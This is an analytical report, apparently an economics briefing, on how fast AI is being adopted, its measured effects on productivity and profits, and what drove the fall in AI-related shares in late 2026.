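| Overbuilding | Strong fit | Little evidence | Strong fit for telecoms |
| Competition | Strong fit | Little evidence | Strong fit for telecoms |
| Tighter credit | Made the fall worse | Probably important | Important for companies in debt |

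Overbuilding and a lag are hard to separate completely, because a network is too big only relative to the traffic it has so far. But a rough calculation for the railways puts an upper limit on how much of the fall in share prices delay could have caused. If investors required 5% a year and learned that every pound of profit would come eleven years late, railway shares should have fallen by 42%. That is an upper limit because the companies kept earning money throughout those eleven years, yet the shares actually fell by 64%.

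A fall caused only by delay should also reverse as the gains arrive, at least for investors who can wait. Amazon's shareholders did recover their losses this way. But railway shareholders still earned less once the trains were as busy as before, because they had paid too much for the track and now shared the traffic with other lines. WorldCom's shareholders had lost everything by the time demand caught up.

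## How fast has AI spread, and what has it added to output and profits?

By May 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images) in their jobs, but it helped with only about 6% of all working hours. Experiments on single tasks mostly find large gains, but most executives report no effect on their firm's productivity so far. National productivity figures fluctuate too much to show an effect of the expected size.

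### Many users, few hours

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey American adults every quarter. In August 2024, 33% of workers told them they used generative AI for their jobs, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), compared with the 45% of May 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives stricter measures from the same survey:

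| | Around late 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which it helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

By workers' own estimates, AI saves them about 21 minutes for each hour they work with it (hours saved divided by hours assisted). Work that would have taken 81 minutes takes 60, a saving of about a quarter, which is similar to what many experiments find. AI's effect on the whole economy is small mainly because people use it for so few of their working hours. The estimates are uncertain, though, because it is hard to judge how long a job would have taken without AI.

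A separate survey of 23,717 employees in February 2026 also found that more people try AI than rely on it. Half used it, but only 28% used it at least a few times a week and 13% used it every day, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*.

Bick and his co-authors also asked workers which of their tasks they used AI for. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used it. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by most of the workers who perform them. About 61% of those who read documents for technical information used AI to help, while nobody reported using it to drive a truck. Only 17% of medical secretaries used AI, although a common method of predicting use from workers' tasks had put the figure at 61%. Privacy rules may explain part of that gap.

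Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. The researchers think people learn from experience. If so, AI could be used in many more working hours without gaining new users. But keen users probably started earlier, so the survey can't show how much of the difference comes from learning.

### Why surveys of firms disagree

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. An executive order then led the Bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the question. The new wording doesn't seem to have changed the answers much, since the figure was 25.0%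 at the start of November.

Other sources give much higher numbers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and with payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives for *Firm Data on AI*. Lane reports on a European Central Bank survey of 5,000 firms.

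| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp | Ramp's US business customers that paid for AI in September 2026 | 56% |
| ECB | Euro area firms whose employees use AI at all | about 67% |
| ECB | Euro area firms that use AI significantly | 7% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia that use AI | 69% |
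| McKinsey | Respondents in 97 countries whose organisation regularly uses AI | nearly 90% |

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* used a supplement to the Census Bureau's business survey and found that 18% of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. Those firms employed 32% of workers; the 18% figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. Employees can also use AI without their managers knowing, and a firm that pays for AI may hardly use it.

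The ECB's two figures are the most useful because they come from the same firms. About two-thirds of the firms used AI, but only about one in ten of those users made significant use of it. With earlier technologies, the large gains came from reorganising work, and few firms are likely to have reorganised around something they use only occasionally.

However, use inside firms is growing quickly. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's business version produced seven times as much text in March 2026 as in June 2025. It produced four times as much for organisations that already had it in June 2025, so these customers accounted for half of the growth. All of the researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, and the quantity of text doesn't measure its value. Still, firms that quadruple their use in nine months probably find it useful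 for something.

### Faster than earlier technologies

AI has spread much faster among euro area employees than personal computers or the internet did, which fits a longer trend. Lane cites Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, who found that the average time from a technology's invention to its adoption has shortened in recent decades. Each of their averages covers 350 technologies.

Studies of this kind can exaggerate the trend. If a technology invented in 2015 was already in use by 2025, it can't have taken more than ten years, and 2015 inventions that take longer to adopt aren't in the data yet. The researchers therefore left out everything invented after 2010. This only reduces the problem, because an invention from 2009 still can't have a recorded wait of more than 16 years.

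Fast adoption shortens the productivity lag only if slow adoption caused it. More than half of the power in American factories was electric by 1919, but productivity jumped in the following decade. Lane adds that fast adoption gives workers and businesses less time to adjust.

### From a task to a company

Experiments on individual tasks have produced very different results. One found that ChatGPT cut the time for professional writing by 40% and raised its quality by 18%. Customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and novices gained most. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming experiment in which people with an AI assistant finished 56% faster. But Frey cites a trial in which experienced programmers, working on software they knew well, took 19% longer with AI because they spent time prompting,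 waiting and correcting.

That trial used tools from early 2025, and AI has become much better at programming since. Its result is therefore less useful for estimating the effect of today's tools than for showing that checking AI's work can take more time than AI saves.

Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov et al. said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year.

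An executive could easily miss a useful gain, such as saving 2% of working hours, because one large order can change a firm's output by more than that. Studies that measure productivity directly don't agree either. Lane cites an analysis in which adopting AI raised productivity at European firms by 4%, because workers had more capital to work with, whereas American factories that adopted older kinds of AI became less productive at first.

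The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, even though AI's effect on productivity isn't clear in national data. Executives have a reason to tell investors that their expensive AI purchases are working.

### Slok's comparison of profit margins

Torsten Slok's evidence that AI hasn't paid off outside technology companies is the profit-margin comparison mentioned earlier, which uses data from Bloomberg and Macrobond. Margins rose sharply at the seven technology giants but stayed near 10% at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. By October 2026 he was warning of "zero financial payoff" at many firms (Moore, 2026, *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*).

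These profit figures are a weak test of whether AI works, because several of the seven giants sell chips, computing or AI services, and their margins mostly reflect what they earn as suppliers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that technology companies have learned to use AI productively and others haven't.

Margins can also stay flat while productivity rises. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million, and AI cuts its costs by 5%. If its competitors make the same saving, the company and its competitors may all have to lower their prices by 5%. The company then has revenue of $95 million and costs of $85.5 million, so its margin is still 10% and its customers have received the whole benefit.

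Even if companies kept all the savings, the effect on profits would be hard to see. If wages are 30% of a typical company's revenue (an invented figure) and AI saves 2.2% of working hours, the saving is worth about 0.7% of revenue. A 10% profit margin would rise to 10.7%, before paying for the AI. Changes in tariffs, interest rates or demand could easily hide that increase. Some companies also have lower profits now because they are paying for consultants and training in the hope of later gains, as Ricoh did.

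Apollo sells investments that compete with shares, so Slok's conclusion is worth checking against other sources. The survey by Yotzov and his co-authors supports him on productivity. McKinsey's 2026 survey is more favourable on profits, with 37% of respondents crediting AI with some increase in operating profit. A year earlier, McKinsey reported that more than 80% of companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide profit. The share that benefits may have grown, but the two questions may not be comparable. McKinsey also earns money by advising companies on AI. Small gains at a third of companies would barely change the average margin, so the evidence supports "little payoff so far" better than "zero".

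In September 2025, Apollo also published a chart of Census data titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". The rate for companies with at least 250 employees had fallen from about 14% to 12% over the summer. The Census Bureau broadened its question that November, so the old and new levels can't be compared, but the decline didn't last. Under the new question, the rate for these companies rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

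Lane reports that since 2023, listed companies in the euro area's AI-intensive industries have increased their revenue and earnings faster than other companies and had better margins. The difference shrinks substantially without banks and other financial companies, whose profits depend heavily on interest rates.

### National productivity

American output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) reports that forecasters had expected 2.8%. An annualised rate is the growth a year would show if every quarter matched this one, so output per hour actually rose by about 0.9% in the quarter. Over the whole year it rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business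 productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is faster than the 1.3% a year of 2004–15 but well below the 2.8% of the computer surge.

The timing doesn't suggest AI caused the improvement. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the faster growth to the beginning of 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Late in 2023, only 3 to 5% of businesses told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services. Since then AI has spread while productivity growth has slowed, from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, according to Trading Economics' *US Q3 Productivity Growth Confirmed at 2-Year High* (2026). AI may still have helped, if growth would otherwise have slowed even more.

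Output per hour can also rise because firms work people and machines harder, or because workers have more equipment or skills. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's adjusted measure, which excludes these factors, grew by only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025, when output per hour was growing by more than 2% a year. So most of the 2025 growth in output per hour seems to have come from these factors rather than from greater efficiency.

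AI may have contributed more than the adjusted measure shows. A company that buys computing equipment for AI has more capital per worker, so the measure may leave out any resulting rise in output per hour. If firms are also building know-how that statisticians don't count, measured efficiency will be too low for now. The adjustment is also an estimate, because nobody directly observes how intensively an economy uses its workers and equipment.

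Official figures on total factor productivity take much longer to appear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* of 20 November 2026 covers 2025, so it can't show whether productivity grew faster in the industries that use AI most than in others as AI use grew in 2026.

### Why a few quarters can't isolate AI

AI saved 1.62% of working hours in early 2025 and 2.16% a year later, according to survey data in FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026). If workers used all the time saved to produce more, AI would have added about half a percentage point to the year's growth in output per hour. The effect could be smaller if they spent the time on something else, or larger if AI also improved the quality of their work.

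Quarterly productivity growth varies by much more than half a point. The Productivity Institute reports annualised growth of 4.1% in the second quarter of 2025 and 4.9% in the third, but growth over the first half of the year was only 0.3%, so productivity must have fallen at an annualised rate of more than 3% in the first quarter. AI's effect on productivity can't have changed that much in three months. Changes in tariffs are a more likely reason for swings like these.

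Suppose quarterly growth typically misses its underlying trend by 2.5 points, and the misses are unrelated to each other. Averaging four quarters halves the typical miss to 1.25 points, which is still more than twice the effect that researchers are looking for. (The 2.5 is invented, but the swings of 2025 were larger.)

Revisions to productivity data can be nearly as large as the effect of AI. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. The output estimates didn't change, so estimated productivity growth rose to 5.2% for the third quarter of 2025, and average growth over the current business cycle rose from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

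Companies that maintain their output with fewer people raise their measured productivity, whether they use AI or make their staff work harder. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests that weak hiring may also be holding productivity back.

Comparing industries would be more convincing than using a national average. If AI were raising productivity, growth should be faster in information, finance and professional services, where large firms use it most, than in construction or restaurants. Manufacturing productivity grew at only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which fits that pattern, but a single quarter is unreliable evidence for an industry, as it is for a country.

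### How much could AI add?

Forecasts usually start from a simple multiplication:

gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy's work that AI does × saving on that work

If AI does 10% of the work after ten years and saves a quarter of its cost, productivity is about 2.5% higher, or 0.25 percentage points a year. Economists disagree about both numbers, and some also expect AI to speed up invention. Lane collects forecasts by Acemoglu, Bergaud, Aghion and Bunel, the OECD, Goldman Sachs and McKinsey, along with scenarios by the ECB's own staff:

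| Forecast | Measure | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity | at most 0.07 |
| ECB staff, slow adoption | Total factor productivity | about 0.2 |
| ECB staff, fast adoption | Total factor productivity | 0.3–0.4 |
| Bergaud | Euro area productivity | 0.29 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Total factor productivity | 0.68 |
| OECD | Labour productivity where AI use is high | 0.4–1.3 |
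| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Labour productivity | about 1.5 |
| McKinsey, 2023 | Productivity, including other automation | up to 3.4 |

Adoption is already on the ECB's fast path, which assumes that 40% of employees use AI after three years instead of ten. But that adds only 0.1 to 0.2 points a year in these scenarios, while the surge from computers added about 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth. An investor could be right about how quickly people adopt AI and still be badly wrong about how much it adds.

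Acemoglu's forecast is already hard to reconcile with workers' reports that AI saves 2.2% of working hours. Labour makes up about two-thirds of the inputs in the usual calculation, so this saving would raise total factor productivity by about 1.5% if all the time went into extra output. That is more than twice the gain he considers likely over ten years. Workers may be exaggerating, or saving time without producing more, and the cost of running the AI must be subtracted from the gain. If none of these explains the difference, his forecast is too low.

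### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Frey thinks the gains will be disappointing because somebody has to check what AI produces. The net saving is the time AI takes off the first draft minus the time people spend checking it. If a lawyer needs an hour to write a summary, and AI writes one in five minutes that takes her 20 minutes to check, she saves 35 minutes. If she has to look up every case herself, checking may take an hour, and she loses five minutes.

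Unlike a search engine, AI can invent sources, and a reader needs expertise to notice. In 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion with citations AI had made up, and opposing lawyers found the errors. Frey also worries that firms will hire fewer junior staff and eventually have nobody who can check AI's output.

The bottleneck can limit the gains no matter how good AI becomes at drafting. If a report takes eight hours to write and two to approve, instant writing makes the whole job only five times faster. To gain more, the firm has to speed up approval.

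Frey's argument is strongest in law, medicine and finance, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, and weaker where a computer can test the result, as it often can with software. He also thinks better audit trails and clearer professional standards would help, but that institutions will take time to develop them, so part of his argument supports a long lag rather than a small gain.

### 2026, 2030 or later?

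Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who described the productivity J-curve, thinks the upturn has begun. Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs expects it around 2030 at the earliest. She bases her estimate on how computers affected productivity in different industries, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*. She found a small loss for the first four years, a statistically significant gain only after eight years, and a peak of about 0.6 points in year 12. With 1981 as the starting year for the personal computer and 2022 for ChatGPT, the same timing would put AI's peak in about 2034.

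Peng also found that each dollar of computer and communications hardware needed at least $1.70 of spending on software, data and reorganisation. Firms didn't spend much more on reorganisation until the mid-1990s. The industries that spent heavily on redesigning work gained the most, rather than those that bought computers first. Spending on AI hardware is growing faster than spending on computers did at the same stage, but spending on reorganisation seems to be growing more slowly. If so, 2026 is early for the upturn Brynjolfsson sees.

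Her dates depend heavily on the starting point. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the computer era from 1971, and national productivity growth didn't pick up until 24 years later. The same lag after 2022 would last until 2046. Someone who dates the AI era from the machine-learning boom of the early 2010s would expect large gains already. One earlier technology isn't enough evidence to determine which starting date is right.

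Brynjolfsson's view has a different weakness, which is that people can read either poor or good figures as support for it, because the J-curve predicts poor figures while firms invest and good ones afterwards. A good test would need a separate measure of how much firms spend on reorganisation. An Atlanta Fed survey implies about $280 billion of AI-related intangible spending in 2026, but Goldman's economists acknowledge that official statistics may miss some of this spending.

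### A light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope?

Baily, Byrne and their co-authors ask whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope, because that affects how long the gains will last. The light bulb made work in dim buildings safer and easier, but once every workplace had electric light, it had little more to add and productivity growth went back to normal. The dynamo, which generates electric power, led to new factory layouts and new products, so one round of gains followed another. The microscope improved research, which can keep growth higher as long as researchers keep making discoveries with it.

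Suppose a technology raises output per hour by 10% over ten years. If it resembles a light bulb, annual growth is about one percentage point higher for those ten years and then falls back. If it resembles a dynamo, further inventions may bring a second gain of 10%, and perhaps a third. If it resembles a microscope, growth might stay higher indefinitely.

Baily and his co-authors conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a research tool, like the microscope. They base this on its widening use, continuing improvements in the models, patents, company statements and case studies in four industries. This evidence makes a reasonable case for large gains eventually, but it is qualitative and doesn't establish when they will arrive. They expect the process to be slow. The gains from better research could come last, because a company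 that discovers a drug sooner still has to test it on patients and build a factory to make it.

### Can AI do its own reorganising?

One reason the lag may be shorter for AI is that its users need little new equipment. A factory owner who wanted electric power needed motors, wiring and often a new building, whereas an office worker who wants AI already has a computer and an internet connection. Lane gives this as a reason to expect AI to spread especially quickly and widely.

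Unlike the dynamo, which couldn't redesign a factory, AI can also do some of the work that delayed gains from earlier technologies. An AI agent, which carries out a series of steps by itself, can write software to connect old databases, tidy up records or draft instructions for a new procedure. In the late 1990s, companies installing a large software system spent most of the money on redesigning procedures and training people, so even partial help with that work could save years.

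But some of the delay comes from decisions that managers must make and staff must accept. Even if the idea of letting a clerk approve refunds comes from an AI tool, a manager still has to give her the authority and take responsibility for her mistakes. European firms that make little or no use of AI cite a lack of skills, ethical concerns and incompatible systems, of which better software directly solves only the last. In a survey Lichtenberg reports, more than half of workers had avoided their company's AI tools in the past month and done the work by hand.

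New firms don't have old procedures to replace. Chatterji and his co-authors cite research showing that start-ups built around AI are smaller than comparable firms and have fewer layers of management. In French cotton spinning, most of the improvement came from new mills replacing badly organised ones. If AI's gains come the same way, the lag will depend on how quickly start-ups can take customers from established companies. Many of those companies are among the 493 that Slok is watching.

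## What drove the fall in AI shares in late 2026?

The Nasdaq index fell by 18% between 6 October and 20 November 2026 and had regained about a third of the loss by 4 December. Doubts about when AI would pay off may explain part of the decline in October. The worst days in November had more immediate causes, especially the American midterm elections and a crisis at Nvidia, and worries about debt probably made the falls larger.

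### From the record to the low, and partway back

Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, puts the falls from 6 October to 20 November at 17.9% for the Nasdaq, 11.6% for the broader S&P 500 and 47.5% for Nvidia. The main dates were:

| Date | Nasdaq close | Change that day | Below record | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | about 27,550 | – | – | Record high |
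| 3 November | 25,372 | +0.8% | 8% | Midterm elections |
| 4 November | about 25,740 | +1.5% | 7% | Democrats win Congress |
| 5 November | about 24,300 | −5.5% | 12% | Chip and data-centre shares plunge |
| 13 November | 25,136 | −0.9% | 9% | Day after Nvidia's chief executive resigns |
| 20 November | 22,618 | −5.3% | 18% | Anthropic's second day of trading |
| 23 November | 24,090 | +6.5% | 13% | Nvidia reinstates its chief executive |
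| 4 December | 24,187 | −2.4% | 12% | Report that OpenAI is missing its revenue target |

(The levels marked "about" follow from reported percentage changes.)

The index was already 8% below its record when Americans voted. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech sell-off offsets industrial gains* (2026) reports a 5.2% fall in October, with steady selling of chipmaker shares.

The Nasdaq fell into correction on 5 November. That day's drop was its fifth of more than 500 points since mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). But by 13 November the index was back within 1% of its election-day close, even though Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, had resigned the day before.

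Most of the lasting decline in November came in the following week, when the Nasdaq fell by 10%. In index points, about 44% of the fall from the record to the low came before the election result, 5% between the result and 13 November, and 51% in the week to 20 November. An explanation based only on the November news therefore leaves out nearly half of the fall.

On 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. The company's shares rose 31.5% that day, and the Nasdaq had its best day since April 2025, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). Choe (2026) reports in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* that AI shares fell again the next day while much of the rest of the market rose.

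### Which companies lost most

The losses differed greatly between kinds of company. The economist Baker (2026), in *The Beginning of the End for the AI Bubble?*, compared share prices over the week of the election. Specialist AI cloud companies, often called *neoclouds*, buy AI chips and rent out access to them, and they did much worse than most hyperscalers:

| Group | Week to 6 November | Later |
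|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Micron −22%, Intel −14%, Nvidia −9% | Nvidia −23% in the week to 20 November, +31% on 23 November, −8% on 4 December |
| Neoclouds | Nebius −16%, CoreWeave −15%, Iren −10% | CoreWeave −12% on 20 November, +22% on 23 November, about −12% on 4 December |
| Hyperscalers | Oracle −11%, Meta −1%, Microsoft +2%, Alphabet +2%, Amazon +8% | Alphabet and Meta up more than 6% on 23 November; Oracle at a three-year low on 4 December |

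Some of the chipmakers had risen enormously before they fell. Micron was still worth almost three times as much on 6 November as a year earlier. CoreWeave and Oracle had lost more than half their value over the same year. Most of CoreWeave's loss was recent. The Straits Times reported that its shares had fallen by at least half since 6 October.

Software companies seem to have depended more on their own results. AppLovin, which makes advertising software, rallied on the morning of 5 November after reporting good profits, according to Associated Press' *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026). SentinelOne, which makes security software, rose on 4 December after raising its forecast, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Palantir, however, fell slightly on 3 November despite beating expectations.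 Three companies can't represent an industry, but these examples don't suggest that investors were abandoning all shares connected with AI.

### How long can each group wait?

A company with cash and other sources of profit can survive a long lag, but one that has borrowed heavily to build for customers who haven't arrived may not, even if its demand forecast is eventually right.

The hyperscalers can wait longest because most of them have large profits from advertising, online shopping or software. But they are spending those profits quickly. Lu puts their spending on chips, data centres and power at $800 billion in 2026. According to Croucher, the ECB found that free cash flow had turned negative for most American hyperscalers this year, and cited forecasts that the biggest technology firms' capital spending could total about $5.5 trillion by 2030. Their earnings had so far roughly kept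 pace with what investors expected.

Some of those earnings depend on the boom itself. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, notes that Alphabet and Amazon report income from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic. If Anthropic's value falls, that part of their profit falls too, even if their customers buy the same things as before.

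The companies have also committed to large future payments that they don't record as debt. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*, the ECB used company filings to estimate these commitments at more than $4 trillion for eight firms, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets. The Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies.

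Most of this comes from how companies rent data centres. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease at $2 billion a year for a data centre that will open in 2028. The owner borrows the construction money from banks or investors, who lend because the hyperscaler has promised to pay. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease as a liability until the building goes into use. If its AI customers arrive three years late, it will have paid $6 billion for space it hardly needed.

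The arrangement makes a company's obligation to pay harder for shareholders to see, though the company would also have that obligation if it borrowed and built the data centre itself. It also removes much of the company's protection against a long lag, since the company can't save money by cancelling a project it has already promised to pay for.

Some loans will also outlast the equipment they paid for. If a company buys chips that last five years with a loan it repays in equal parts over ten, it will still owe half the loan when the chips are worthless. It will then need new chips while it is still paying for the old ones.

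#### Companies that need lenders to stay patient

Neoclouds are in the weakest position because they have little other business to support them. On 5 November the yearly cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default over five years reached a record 12.7% of the amount insured. Under the common assumption that lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, that price implies a default risk of about 21% a year, or roughly two in three over five years. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also charge for bearing the risk. But investors were clearly worried about whether CoreWeave would survive, and a delay of a few years in the gains from AI could determine whether it does.

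Oracle has some of the same problems, though it is much larger. Baker points out that it lacks the hugely profitable other businesses that its rivals have, and that its longest bond yielded more than 8.7%. Microsoft had also cancelled an agreement to rent computing power from it. Oracle's shares recovered by 12% on 23 November, when it announced that it had all the funding it needed for its computing contract with OpenAI. The announcement gave investors no new information about when AI will raise productivity, so the size of the rise suggests that financing was a large part of what worried them.

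Chipmakers don't have to wait for their customers to gain from AI, because buyers pay when they receive the chips. In November, Nvidia raised its revenue forecast for 2027. But it has also invested in its customers and backed their loans, so it could lose money if they do badly. If a chipmaker invested, say, $10 billion in an AI developer that spent the money on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker would report $10 billion of sales, but nobody outside the two companies would have paid for any AI. Economists call this circular financing. Lu cites a BIS warning that more than half of the investment in AI firms comes from other AI firms.

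OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The rate had roughly doubled since the company's spring funding round, but it hadn't grown in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the fourth quarter.

### The case that investors noticed the lag

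Torsten Slok had been warning of a painful repricing since the summer. Lu made a similar case on 21 October, two weeks after the Nasdaq's record high. He argued that five decades of digital innovation had brought wide adoption without the expected productivity gains, and that AI's payoff would probably take decades too, although investors were counting on it by 2027.

Lu also explains why a disappointment could spread. Spending on AI supports economic growth, and growth and enthusiasm raise share prices. Higher share prices add to the wealth of the richest fifth of Americans, who account for about 60% of consumer spending. As construction outgrows the hyperscalers' own cash, it depends increasingly on lenders. AI-related companies' share of new investment-grade bonds rose from 2% in 2023 to 10% in 2026. If one part of this loop weakens, it can weaken the others.

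Many professional investors shared some of these doubts. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, reports that in Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, a record net 38% thought companies were investing too much in AI (the share who thought so minus the share who thought companies were investing too little). In the same survey, 52% expected at least one of the biggest builders of AI infrastructure to announce spending cuts within six months.

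The survey supports the idea that investors had lost confidence in the spending, but it doesn't show why. A fund manager could think companies are overinvesting because the gains will be late or small, or because too many companies are building the same thing. The fund managers also answered after AI shares had been falling for weeks, which may have made them more pessimistic.

Neither Slok nor Lu identified an event that would have made investors change their forecasts in October or November. The news about profits was mostly good. Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026) reported that companies in the S&P 500 were on course to report earnings per share nearly 33% higher than a year before, the third straight quarter of growth above 25%.

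The national productivity figures released on 5 November, the day the Nasdaq fell by 5.5%, were also better than expected. If investors had been looking to those figures for signs of a lag, the news should have helped AI shares. But investors can learn very little about AI from a single quarter's figures, so sensible ones may have ignored them.

The size of the daily movements is another problem. At a discount rate of 10%, the whole 18% fall is what would happen if investors learned that every company's profits would come about two years later than they had thought, which is believable over six weeks. But by the same calculation, Nvidia's rise on 23 November would mean that investors learned over a weekend that its profits would come almost three years sooner. They learned no such thing, so something other than the expected date of AI's gains must have been moving Nvidia's shares.

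OpenAI's missed target is the best evidence for the lag explanation. The Wall Street Journal reported the miss during trading in Tokyo on 4 December. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% by the close, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). That drop of about 19% came before the American jobs report and the start of trading in New York.

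Investors evidently cared about weak AI revenue. But OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, had also received a muted response, and customers may have chosen a competitor. Slow adoption should lower revenue across the industry, while competition only moves it from one developer to another. The report also came out two months after the Nasdaq's record, so it can't explain the earlier falls.

### Interest rates

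Higher interest rates reduce the value of distant profits and make data centres more expensive to finance. Inflation was high in autumn 2026, partly because of the war with Iran, and the Federal Reserve was raising rates. On 13 November the American government paid about 5.14% to borrow for ten years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026), and traders saw an 87% chance of another rate rise in December.

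Higher interest rates plausibly explain part of the October decline. Worries about how neoclouds would finance themselves had persisted since rates climbed in late summer. Higher rates hurt a business that plans to borrow for years before it makes a profit, because its interest bill rises and investors discount its eventual profit more heavily.

Rising bond yields fit the timing of the falls in November and December much less well, because yields were steadying or falling on three of the days when shares fell. Yields had fallen after the election and were steadying on the morning of 5 November. Government bonds rallied on 20 November, according to KSL's *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year*, so their yields fell. On 4 December the ten-year yield fell from 5.08% to 5.02% while the Nasdaq lost 2.4%.

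A fall in government bond yields doesn't rule out interest rates as a cause. Frightened investors often sell shares and buy government bonds, which pushes yields down. At the same time, lenders may charge a company like CoreWeave a larger premium over government rates to cover the risk of default, so its borrowing costs can rise while the government's fall.

### The elections and data centres

Democrats won control of Congress and many governorships on 3 November, and voters in several places backed moratoriums on data centres. Residents had complained about the centres' use of power and water. Analysts at UBS estimated that about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028 could be at risk from construction pauses.

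Baker thinks the strength of the opposition to data centres was the news that mattered, because people had already been doubting AI's profits for months. The opposition should hurt neoclouds most, since data centres are their whole business. Chipmakers would also lose orders. The hyperscalers might even benefit from building less, because they would borrow less for projects that may not be profitable.

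Share prices that week mostly moved as Baker describes. The day after the election, Microsoft rose by 6.7% and Amazon by 6.2%, while Nvidia fell by 3.2%, according to Yicai's *美股收涨* (2026). Hyperscalers fell on 5 November, but by much less than chipmakers, and three of the four largest finished the week higher. Baker openly hopes that the AI bubble will collapse, but the share prices he reports support his account.

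This pattern is harder to explain if investors simply expected the gains from AI to come later. Amazon and Microsoft would also have had to wait longer for a return on their spending, so their shares should have fallen somewhat. Their shares could have risen only if investors expected the companies to spend less as a result.

But the election can't have caused the October decline unless investors already expected the result. It also did little lasting harm to the Nasdaq as a whole, which by 13 November had regained more than half of its 5 November loss and was within 1% of its election-day close. The effect on neoclouds and their lenders was probably more serious.

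### Nvidia's crisis

Huang resigned on 12 November during a personal scandal that had raised national-security concerns. Thomas Hayes, chairman of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, called the resignation a short-term "death blow" to the industry because he thought Nvidia would stop financing its customers. On 20 November, Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, was investigating Nvidia's accounting. Nvidia's shares fell 14% that day despite excellent results earlier in the week.

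Nvidia's fall accounts for less than a quarter of the market's loss that week. Its shares fell by nearly 23% in five days and were worth roughly $3 trillion on 20 November, so shareholders lost about $0.9 trillion. Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in total. Nvidia's troubles could explain the other $3 trillion only if they spread to its customers, its suppliers and companies that depend on the same enthusiasm for AI.

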